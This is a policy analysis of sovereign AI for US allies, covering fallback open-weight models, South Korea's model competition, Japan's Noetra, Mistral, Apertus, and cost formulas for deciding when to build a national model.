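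One reply is that having a choice of suppliers matters more than owning one. Meinhardt and colleagues' advice to widen choice and accept some dependence is consistent with this view, though they do not address Kaltheuner and Saari directly. Domestic ownership can also be temporary. Aleph Alpha was a leading national hope in Germany until the Canadian company Cohere acquired it. A customer that can switch models is less exposed to such a sale, or to a price rise, than one committed to a national company.

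Being able to switch suppliers protects a customer well against the decisions of a single company, but less well against the US government, because the strongest alternatives to one American supplier are usually American too. The June order named only Anthropic, so a customer with an OpenAI contract could have switched, but an order covering all frontier models would have cut off both suppliers.

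Kaltheuner and Saari are right that calling a system sovereign does not by itself reduce dependence, and that subsidies can increase it. But their argument is stronger against arrangements that tie a customer to one supplier than against local control in general. An open-weight model on a government's own server also creates habits and costs, but its developer cannot raise the price of a copy the government already has.

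### Two suppliers and a tested fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep one open-weight model as a fallback, ideally in domestic data centres. But they also say that only the United States and China produce frontier models, so for sensitive work a US ally will probably have to choose two American companies, or one American company and a weaker supplier such as Mistral, and rely on the fallback if Washington restricts them all.

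They also recommend storing the weights locally, because a government can close a hosted service or a download site as easily as an API. The weights are of little use without enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, leaving none for processing requests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors.

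Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller model needs much less hardware and may be good enough, since much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not require a frontier model.

The switch to the fallback also needs regular testing. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and a server sized for ten users will not support a whole ministry. A health ministry could stop using its American API for a day, send the real workload to the fallback, and record how many patient summaries contain errors and how long staff wait. It would then know which services could continue after a cutoff and which would have to return to paper.

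## What national model programmes cost and have produced

A country can use a foreign model as a fallback as long as foreign developers keep publishing good weights, but they may stop or tighten their terms. A business that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models already needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3 (Kan, Wang and Patel, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, 2026). Some governments pay for training at home because of worries like this. The cost depends mostly on how far behind the leading models they are willing to be.

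### What a competitive model needs

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and until recently they all had to be at one site. This is hard in Europe because no single site has enough power, its chips are few and scattered, and its governments struggle to coordinate, according to Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute* (2026).

For a data centre, the price of electricity matters less than getting enough of it. *Tomorrow's market today* (2026), by the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, calculates that a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. A server full of the newest AI chips could use that electricity to earn about $8,540 in rent at Amazon's list prices, so doubling the electricity price would take only about another 1 percent of the revenue. The buildings and chips cost far more, and European data-centre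 developers struggle to raise the money for them.

In the first round of South Korea's national model competition, the government also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took the money.

A model soon falls behind its rivals, so its developer must find the money to train another. By spring 2026 the two leading frontier developers, neither of them European, had combined revenue of about $60 billion a year, according to an expert report for the EU's AI Office summarised in Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office*. European developers earned about 1 percent as much as their American counterparts. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels economics think tank, had warned that EU policy focused on hardware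 and overlooked the lack of large business markets where developers could recover training costs.

Getting close to the frontier may not be enough to win those customers. Leicht (2026) notes in *The Moonshot* that Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing power to its rival Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that companies see no business case for being second-best.

### The cost of leading and of following

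The cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of about 2.4 every year, according to Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025). The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of nearly four, because chips and training methods improve. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites Epoch AI's estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

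If a frontier training run costs $1 billion in 2027, then at those rates a run would cost $2.4 billion in 2028 and about $5.8 billion in 2029, for a three-year total of about $9.2 billion. Matching the 2027 model would cost about $250 million in 2028 and a little over $60 million in 2029. The rates date from early 2025 and may have changed. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the computers that serve users, so the total cost of staying at the frontier would be well above $9.2 billion.

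The Korean start-up Motif Technologies shows that following the leading AI developers can be cheap. It has 768 Nvidia B200 processors and fewer than 30 employees. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for its Motif 3 model cost about $15 million, including experiments, and they rate it the best open-weight model from outside China.

The price of a European frontier model is sometimes put much higher, at €800 billion over three years, but the origin of this figure is unclear. Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, attributes the idea only to "some" who imagine that the EU could catch up this way, and is plainly sceptical. The figure may come from *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose contributors include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former European commissioner Margrethe Vestager. That strategy concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models, citing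 the high cost of a European frontier project.

The €800 billion figure, whoever produced it, cannot be the cost of training alone. It is more than $900 billion, roughly a hundred times the $9.2 billion in the example above. Spread over three years, the annual amount would exceed Amazon's capital spending for 2026. The figure makes sense only if it includes the up-front cost of building the data centres and power supply Europe would need to serve a very large number of users.

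It would also have to assume that Washington would let Europe buy the chips and that money would persuade researchers to move, all within three years. The €800 billion would be a gross cost, though, since the owners could recover some of it by renting out spare data centres or selling access to the model. Aghion and Vestager's group makes a larger proposal for computing power in general. It wants Europe to commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity from 5 to 15 percent by 2030, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026).

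Leicht argues that no middle power could pay for a frontier project alone. Private capital markets outside the United States are too shallow, so governments would have to pay most of the cost, possibly under American pressure to stop. National programmes have so far produced much more modest results.

### What governments have funded

The CNAS index of sovereign AI projects grew from one entry in January 2023 to 184 by mid-2026. Most of the 67 countries in it have done little. Two-fifths back a single project, and ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of the projects. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time, made up 80 percent of the projects begun in the first half of 2026, and data projects made up only 5 percent. Only a few places, including South Korea, Britain, India and Taiwan, have working programmes in compute, models and data.

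The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, because more governments fear losing access to foreign models. CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's size. But size is only a rough guide to ability. In South Korea's competition, the two start-ups' models beat models more than twice as large from teams backed by the country's big conglomerates.

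### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 the Korean government announced a competition to develop models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign developer. Fifteen groups of companies applied and five started. The government evaluates them about every six months, drops the weakest and moves its support to the others. The total public budget is about $350 million. In the first round the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100s from two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, and gave it to the other three.

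Officials planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). They dropped NC AI, which came last, and Naver, because its model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen (encoders turn pictures and sound into input for a language model). Kan and colleagues report that the rules on borrowed parts were unclear until the teams had submitted their models. The strict ruling made Korea's programme more independent of foreign technology, but perhaps not in a very useful way, since Alibaba cannot withdraw an encoder that Naver has already downloaded.

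Motif took the vacant place and produced the best benchmark result in August. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index, on which Motif 3 scored 47. Claude Opus scored 63, Fable 5 scored 62 and GPT-5.6 scored 61, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The competition's original goal was 95 percent of frontier performance, which would have required a score above 57. American companies have since released stronger models.

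The science ministry then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 percent of the score, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Motif came first in the benchmarks but last in the other two. Kan and colleagues call this baffling. They object that users knew which company had made each model, and that the experts scored vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact".

The ministry may still have been right, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it more useful. But the more than 200 people in the user tests knew which model they were using, though the names would have been easy to hide. Nobody can therefore tell whether they disliked Motif 3 or preferred companies they had heard of.

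The best remaining model, Upstage's, scores about 37. It can also run on processors from the Korean firm FuriosaAI, an advantage the index does not measure. The ministry is considering whether to concentrate its money on one developer because the gap with the American models is so wide. For now it is keeping all three teams and giving them 1,000 Nvidia B200s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026).

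### Japan, France, Canada and Britain

Japan has chosen one large venture, Noetra, instead of a competition. Noetra's planned data centre is to have a capacity of 140 megawatts, according to NVIDIA (2026). It is to have 27,500 Rubin processors, about 36 times as many as Motif has and of a newer type. According to the market research firm IDC (2026), the economy ministry's programme, which includes the data centre, commits one trillion yen (several billion dollars), including 387.3 billion yen in the first year.

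Noetra is a private consortium in which SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda hold the majority. Nobody has disclosed what the data centre will cost, and Nvidia is supplying all the computing equipment, as The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* reports. There are no results to judge yet. Noetra is aiming at factories, transport and robots, where Japanese companies have data that American developers lack, so an index of general ability may not be the right measure of its models when they arrive.

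France's Mistral has raised most of its money privately. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports that investors valued it at $13.7 billion in early 2026, and that in February it closed an $830 million debt package backed by 13,800 Nvidia processors near Paris. Brookings finds that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. It also earns money by hosting other developers' models and selling computing capacity. Mistral still trains its own models, but by Keynes's count Europe has only one of the top 64 language models.

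Canada announced a C$2 billion strategy for AI computing in 2024 and promised up to C$240 million of it to support Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments. Customers can run the models privately, which suits buyers who want control but don't want to train their own. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha in April 2026 shows that one ally's national programme can end up strengthening another's. AI Central argues that this risk is built in, because private investors expect to sell eventually and a public mandate cannot stop them.

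Britain set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic AI companies and research. This is more than South Korea's competition budget, but the British money has a broader purpose, so the two sums can't be fairly compared as spending on models.

### Apertus and the translators of Ticino

Switzerland, which has no defence treaty with the United States, built Apertus, the national model with the best-documented public use. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the weights. About 40 percent of the data is in languages other than English.

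The canton of Ticino has many documents to translate between Italian, German, French and other languages, often with private information about residents. Its employees may use online translators such as DeepL, but must follow strict data rules and sometimes remove names and other details by hand. The canton therefore wanted a translator in its own data centre. The local company Artificialy retrained the smaller Apertus for this with translation data, then with human translations and feedback. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the company's test scores:

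| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before retraining | 90% |
| Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B, after retraining | 94% |

The scores suggest that retraining a small model can raise its score on one narrow task by a few points, with no need for a larger model. At one byte per parameter, Apertus 8B takes about a tenth of one H100's memory. But Artificialy sells the tool and ran the tests, so the scores need outside confirmation. They also don't show that Apertus is a better base than Llama, because EPFL gives no score for a retrained Llama Scout, which might have gained just as much.

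The weaker local model is good enough for translation because the task is narrow. A frontier model might translate slightly better, but officials would have to anonymise every page first, so they would probably still prefer the local tool. About 100 employees were to test it before a wider launch, and their feedback will be better evidence of its usefulness than the benchmark.

Ticino could have done this without a Swiss model, since an earlier version of the tool ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The canton switched to Apertus partly because it scored well and partly because its developers had documented the training data, which officials considered an ethical duty for a public body. The case is therefore stronger evidence for running and retraining models locally than for training a national one.

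Other users have found Apertus less adequate. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found that even version 1.5, from July 2026, strayed from its source documents more than commercial models did, and has not used it in client projects. Artificialy itself finds that Apertus trails other open-weight models on tasks that require several actions in a row. One of its researchers estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

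### Is it good industrial policy?

Few of these programmes can justify their cost by the quality of the model alone, since a government could download a stronger one for free. Supporters usually add that the money builds skills, creates jobs, improves the country's bargaining position and protects its language.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Result so far | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
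| South Korea's competition | About $350 million in public money | About 3,000 H100 equivalents in round one | Best model scored 47, against 63 for Claude Opus | Nvidia |
| Japan's Noetra | 44 corporate funders, within a one-trillion-yen state programme | 27,500 Nvidia Rubins planned | No major model yet | Nvidia |
| France's Mistral | $830 million in debt in 2026, besides investors' money | 13,800 Nvidia processors near Paris | Commercial models and a hosting business | Nvidia and Microsoft |
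| Switzerland's Apertus | Public research funding | Nvidia processors in a public supercomputer | About 70 known deployments | Nvidia |

Critics can point to the table's last column. Kan and colleagues explain that Nvidia promotes sovereign AI so eagerly because Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to take most of the new chips, and Nvidia does not want to depend on so few customers. South Korea has announced a $919 billion plan for data centres by 2035, but much of their capacity will probably go to the same two companies. Korean chip designers remain behind Nvidia and AMD.

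A country that owns American chips is less dependent on the United States than one that rents American models, because installed chips keep working and can run any model. If Noetra's models perform poorly, Japan will still have a large data centre, though its chips will lose value every year.

The more serious criticism is that national models are little used. Calcara (2026) argues that profits are moving from frontier models to applications, so Europe should secure access to what it needs from abroad and specialise in trusted software for particular industries. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, the blogger Frederike makes a broader objection, that a popular scenario in which Europe is ruined by failing to act on AI describes the harm from inaction vividly but omits the billions Europe would waste if the scenario's assumptions were wrong. A government that funds a national model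 because it expects to lose foreign access is making a similar bet, though the June export order makes that expectation easier to defend.

The supporters' weakest argument is about jobs. Motif trained its model with fewer than 30 people, so any large gain in employment would have to come from firms that use the models.

Language is a better reason to build a national model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that commercial models often do worse in minority languages, and that Malaysia's ILMU beats global models on Malay tests. Several of them work on Apertus or SEA-LION, so they know the practical difficulties but also have projects to defend. They describe retraining an open model as far cheaper than starting from scratch, and it can solve much of the language problem. Starting from scratch makes more sense when a government wants to know exactly what went into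 the model. Singapore's SEA-LION team gave this kind of transparency as a reason for building one version on Apertus.

The skills that a national model programme builds are probably the strongest argument for it. Engineers who have trained a model can judge, repair and adapt models made elsewhere, and a country that imports AI needs people who can do that too. But the country has to keep those engineers. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif will have to leave Korea to find money and chips now that it has lost its government support.

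A domestic model also helps in negotiations, but only for work it can do. A Korean ministry could refuse a price rise on an American translation service if Upstage's model translates well enough, but the same model would give it little leverage when buying cyber defence tools.

The case for a national model programme is good when it costs tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars, trains people and serves named users. It is much weaker when a single country spends billions in the hope of reaching the frontier. Noetra falls between the two because it is expensive but focuses on a field where Japan already has advantages.

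### How to tell whether a programme has worked

Governments tend to report money spent, chips installed and models released, none of which shows that anybody benefits. Downloads are not much better, because they are a poor measure of use. Apertus has passed four million, but its community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments. There are certainly others he has not heard of, but the difference is still large.

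Better evidence would be whether ministries and companies keep using the model after a subsidy or purchasing rule ends and they are free to choose. If they do, it is probably worth what it costs them. If their payments cover a growing share of the next training run, the programme may eventually survive without public money. Mistral is closer to this than the others, although European developers' 1 percent revenue figure shows that it is still far from it.

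The programme's model should also outperform a cheaper alternative, the best foreign open-weight model the government is willing to trust, retrained on the same national data. Users could compare the two without knowing which is which. If they prefer the retrained foreign model, the benefit of training from scratch would have to be in skills or security, and officials should be able to show evidence of it. For example, they could count how many of the programme's researchers still work in the country three years later, or run a public service on the domestic model for a week with the foreign ones switched off.

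Progress between versions also matters. A model that stays two years behind the frontier may be acceptable for translating letters, but if the gap widens, the programme will gradually lose uses it once had. South Korea set a target of 95 percent of frontier performance and has clearly missed it so far. Its next evaluation will reduce three teams to two. The ministry could hide the models' names from the testers this time and include Motif 3, since its weights are public.

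## Whether to import now, build now or wait

A government that has decided to have a domestic model must still decide when to build it. If it builds one this year, an equally good model may cost a third as much to train next year, or someone may release one for free. If it waits, it keeps the money but still depends on foreign suppliers that can cut off its access.

### Cheaper to follow, dearer to lead

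Models of a given ability get cheaper to train and use every year, while models at the frontier get more expensive to train and use. People often confuse these two trends, which lead to different decisions.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Epoch compared the lowest cost of reaching the same score at different dates, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a hard science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

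The price of a given score drops fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter. Two years later, it drops by 32 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If a ministry has a big job that isn't urgent, such as summarising old archives, and only the newest models can do it, waiting three months could cut a €30 million bill to about €10 million.

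These figures measure the cost of using a model, not training one. Training costs are estimated to fall nearly fourfold a year, so a government that applied the 13-fold figure to its own model programme would budget far too little. Benchmarks are also only a rough guide to the cost of real work, and the rate varies a lot between them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another.

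Costs at the frontier are rising. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running frontier models increases between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Only part of this spending pays for training, but Anthropic probably spent more in those three months than the one trillion yen that Japan's economy ministry has committed to its whole programme.

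Falling prices help importers as well as builders. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models also become cheaper at any given level of ability. The same point weakens the case for replacing imported AI to save money. If a ministry pays €100 million a year for a fixed amount of work, a year later that work would cost about €8 million at the average rate of price decline, or €21 million at the slower rate for older abilities. The ministry will probably find more work for the models, so its bill may not fall. But a domestic developer has to compete with those lower prices, so saving fees is a poor reason to build.

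### How far behind the alternatives are

An ally that waits can use open-weight models in the meantime, but these lag behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

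An ally that refuses to run Chinese weights therefore falls about three months further behind. But the first closed model to reach Ergo's score was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. An ally that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June can now download and keep an American model that is roughly as capable by this measure.

The lag changes quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Averages over longer periods are slightly higher. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, with a gap in ability similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models,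 but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

Models run on a ministry's own server will probably lag further, because the best open models need dozens of processors. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. The lag also depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cyber, the field where the June cutoff worried allies most.

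Allies' own models are further behind the leading closed models than the best open models are. Artificial Analysis ranks Mistral's Large 4, launched in October, as the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It scored 38, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July, scored 44. Nobody seems to have published Mistral's lag in days, but Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when it came out. Closed models had therefore reached Kimi K3's level by about April, which suggests that Large 4 was at least six months behind them at launch.

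| Model | Approximate lag behind the best public closed model |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open weights) | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo (United States, open weights) | 6 months |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 6 months or more at launch |
| South Korea's models | No published figure, but they rank below Large 4 |
| Japan's Noetra | No major model yet |

The 47 that South Korea's Motif 3 scored in August is not directly comparable with Large 4's 38, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between the two results.

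Large 4 is also expensive for its ability. It costs $1.13 per test task at list price, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46 and costs $0.13. But a model's score on a general index can be a poor guide to its usefulness for a particular job. On one cybersecurity test, Large 4 scored 82 percent, while the American models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which declined some of the tasks, scored 0 and 1 percent. A security team that needs help with such tasks could get more from Large 4, even though it is the weaker model overall. However, it scored only 16 percent on another test in the same group.

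These lags also affect how well a fallback would perform if foreign access ended, and so whether the fallback is worth its cost.

### When a fallback pays for itself

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let p be the chance in any year that a country loses access to its foreign models. Losing them would cost the country L if it has no fallback and M if it has one, and the fallback costs c a year. The expected yearly cost is pL without the fallback and pM + c with it, so the fallback pays if

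p(L − M) > c.

Suppose L is €10 billion, M is €3 billion and c is €0.5 billion. The fallback then prevents €7 billion of damage in a cutoff, so it is worth its cost if p exceeds 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 7 percent, which is one cutoff every 14 years. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, which the table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | The fallback pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 7% |
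| The fallback costs only €0.1 billion a year | 1.4% |
| The fallback is poor, so M is €8 billion | 25% |
| The fallback has a 30% chance of failing when needed | 10% |
| The country uses little AI, so L is €2 billion and M is €0.6 billion | 36% |
| The cutoff lasts 18 days and losses build up evenly over a year | It never pays |

The last row assumes a cutoff of 18 days, the length of the Anthropic suspension in June. If a year without access would cost €10 billion and losses build up evenly, 18 days would cost about €0.5 billion without the fallback and €0.15 billion with it. Even if such a cutoff were certain, the fallback would save €0.35 billion, less than it costs to run for a year. Real losses would not build up so evenly, because a hospital could suffer most of the harm on the first day. Still, a large national fallback makes sense mainly as insurance against much longer cutoffs,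 while a small one for emergency services is easier to justify.

The value of p is hard to estimate because there has been only one government-ordered cutoff in about four years of widely used chatbots. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, of 375 releases by four American companies up to May 2026, 11 percent were delayed or never released in the EU, and 7 percent in the UK. But it covers launches rather than withdrawals, and EU or UK regulation may have caused some of the delays.

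Attacks can also cut off access. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. A fallback in the same building as the main system would not help much after such an attack.

Using an average for L is also misleading, because a country is most likely to lose access during a crisis, when the loss would do the most harm. It should use the loss it would suffer then. L also grows as a country adopts more AI. If L and M both grew by half every year while c stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 7 percent to about 3 percent in two years. A government that decides against a fallback now should therefore reconsider the decision soon.

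### Building this year or next

Similar arithmetic applies to training a domestic model. Let C be the cost of building a model with some fixed level of ability, and suppose this cost falls by a factor g each year. The same model will cost C/g next year, so waiting a year saves

C − C/g = C(1 − 1/g).

If C is €6 billion and g is 3, waiting saves €4 billion. The government has to weigh this saving against D, the cost of a year without the model, which includes the model's lost benefits and the extra exposure to a cutoff. If p is 10 percent and the domestic model would serve as the fallback, the exposure costs 10 percent of €7 billion, or €0.7 billion a year. If the other benefits are worth €1 billion a year, D is €1.7 billion, which is well below the €4 billion saved, so waiting is clearly better in the first year.

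A second year of waiting would save only €1.3 billion, because the price has already dropped to €2 billion. That saving is less than D, so the government should build after one year.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Cost of a year without the model (D) | Best time to build |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €1.7 billion | After one year, for €2 billion |
| 3 | €1 billion, because a fallback is already in place | After two years, for €0.7 billion |
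| 3 | €5 billion | Now, for €6 billion |
| 1.2 | €1.7 billion | Now, for €6 billion |

The second row shows how the two decisions affect each other. An open-weight fallback provides most of the protection that a domestic model would, so a country that has one can wait longer to build and spend less when it does. That extra time is part of the fallback's value here.

Some costs, such as land, power connections and salaries, don't fall. If they make up €2 billion of the €6 billion, waiting saves €2.7 billion in the first year instead of €4 billion.

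The formula also assumes that the government will want the same capability next year. If it instead wants a model that stays, for example, one year behind the frontier, it will need a more capable model each year. Frontier training costs grow about 2.4-fold a year, so a project that costs €6 billion now would cost about €14 billion next year, and waiting would save nothing. But if the government built now, it would have to pay again next year to keep up. An official using the formula therefore needs to decide first whether the country needs a particular capability, such as reliable translation, or a model that stays near the frontier.

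### What the published frameworks add

The example leaves out much that matters to a government, and several researchers have proposed fuller frameworks.

Lu and colleagues list seven perspectives on whether to buy or build:

- sovereignty
- privacy, safety and security
- cost
- economic and regional development
- skills, infrastructure and environmental impact
- fit with national language, culture and law
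- how costs and abilities are changing

They argue that a government can sensibly buy AI now and build its own in a few years, because training gets cheaper, open models improve and local engineers gain experience. But they warn of "capability debt", meaning that a country that trains nothing in the meantime will lack the experience it needs later, however cheap chips become. They recommend small investments, such as pilot projects in model training and national benchmarks, to keep the option of building open.

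Lu and colleagues also ask whether people will use the model. They cite a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 88 percent of the business market for API access. They advise governments to avoid fields that a few companies already dominate, such as translation and programming, unless trust or local needs give a public model an advantage. Ticino's translator fits this exception because the canton needed to keep its documents private.

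Their interviews with developers suggest that formulas have little influence on actual decisions about timing. The Apertus team began because Switzerland had just opened a supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia processors. Singapore first trained SEA-LION from scratch, then switched to adapting open models after more developers began to allow commercial use, which the licence for Meta's original Llama had prohibited. The SEA-LION team later shrank its largest model from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters because users in the region could not afford to run the bigger one.

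The weakness of the seven perspectives is that they come without weights, a formula or an estimate of the chance of a cutoff, so two ministers could agree on all seven and still reach opposite decisions.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, do offer a formula. Both work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity. In their model, a government divides a budget between data, compute, models and "norms", meaning local languages and values. Spending x on data, compute or norms produces a capacity between 0 and 1:

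capacity = 1 − e^(−ax).

Here a measures how well the country turns money into results. If x is in billions of euros and a is 1, the first billion raises capacity from 0 to 0.63 and the second raises it only to 0.86. Models follow the same curve but get a bonus if the country has both data and compute:

models = 1 − e^(−ax) + θ × data × compute, up to a maximum of 1.

A country with plenty of data and no compute gets no bonus. The weighted sum of the four capacities is the country's sovereignty, S. The government also chooses its openness to foreign AI, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1. It then tries to maximise its overall welfare:

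W = αS + (1 − α)b ln(1 + kO) − λrO.

α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty relative to openness (O). The benefits of openness depend on b and k and grow more slowly as O rises. The harm from exposure is r per unit of openness, and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk.

Two rules follow from the model. The government should divide its money so that the last euro spent on each of the four areas adds the same amount of sovereignty. It should also increase openness until the next step would bring as much risk as benefit, which happens at

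O* = (1 − α)b/(λr) − 1/k,

or at 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. (A line in the published derivation has a stray −1, but the result is correct without it.)

Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or complete openness is rarely best, but this depends on the values used in their formula. If α is 0.5, b and λ are 1 and k is 4, the best level of openness is about 0.4 when the exposure cost is 0.8. With the same values, full openness is best when the exposure cost is 0.4 or less, and isolation is best when it is 2 or more. The formula is therefore of little use to a government that can't tell which of these exposure costs is closest to its own.

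A more basic problem for an ally deciding when to build is that Singh and Sengupta's model describes a single moment, without falling costs or a chance of cutoff. It also treats spending and openness as separate choices, so building a fallback does not change how much foreign AI a country should use. In practice, a country with a good fallback can import more safely. Singh and Sengupta advise India to adopt domestic fallbacks and exit clauses, but in their equations, spending cannot reduce exposure. They apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, none of which is a treaty ally.

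Clancy and Naugle, from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, use a diagram to show how growth in AI creates shortages of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Shortages prompt investment, but new capacity arrives after a delay that varies by resource, so a country may have enough chips but have to wait for the electricity to run them. Foreign resources can postpone the point at which growth levels off.

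Clancy and Naugle propose to measure sovereignty as the share of a nation's computing power that it controls itself, along with its share of the frontier models it uses. Used alone, this measure can rise when a country loses computing power. A country with 5 units of domestic compute and 15 foreign ones is 25 percent sovereign. If it loses all the foreign compute, it becomes 100 percent sovereign with a quarter of the computing power it had before. Clancy and Naugle avoid this problem by measuring total power separately, and governments that adopt the sovereignty figure should do the same.

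Their model is only a diagram and has not been simulated. It leaves out improvements in training efficiency, which are the main reason to wait, and focuses on rivalry with adversaries, with only a brief mention of dependence on allies. But its point about delays corrects a flaw in the simple example, which treats "build" as one purchase on one date. A government can start early on things that take years and keep their value, such as power connections, training engineers and collecting data. It can put off buying chips and paying for a large training run, because the same performance gets cheaper over time.

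### The second-mover argument

Some people argue that following is a good strategy in its own right. A follower pays less for the same ability, can see which uses of AI are worthwhile before it spends much, and can avoid some of the leaders' failed experiments. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, and a country that copies a published method can skip part of the extra computing. Open-weight models are 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, so a follower may not have to train a model at all.

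Critics reply that by the time late entrants arrive, ministries are already tied to other companies' tools. Lu and colleagues warn that suppliers may end their introductory prices once a department depends on them. In the earlier example, if each year of waiting added €1 billion to the cost of moving ministries to a domestic model, D would rise from €1.7 billion to €2.7 billion. The government should still wait one year, since that saves €4 billion, but the advantage of waiting would be much smaller.

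The evidence on lock-in is mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 had open weights, according to the Mozilla report. Yet closed suppliers took 96 percent of the marketplace's revenue between May and September 2025. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so a health ministry with one large contract is probably more locked in than they are. While it waits, a government can reduce the risk of lock-in by insisting on contracts and software that let it change models, which costs much less than training its own.

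A more serious objection is that AI may speed up AI research. A company with the best model can use it to develop the next one, so a small lead could grow. The follower's savings would then matter less, because the models it could afford would fall further and further behind the best.

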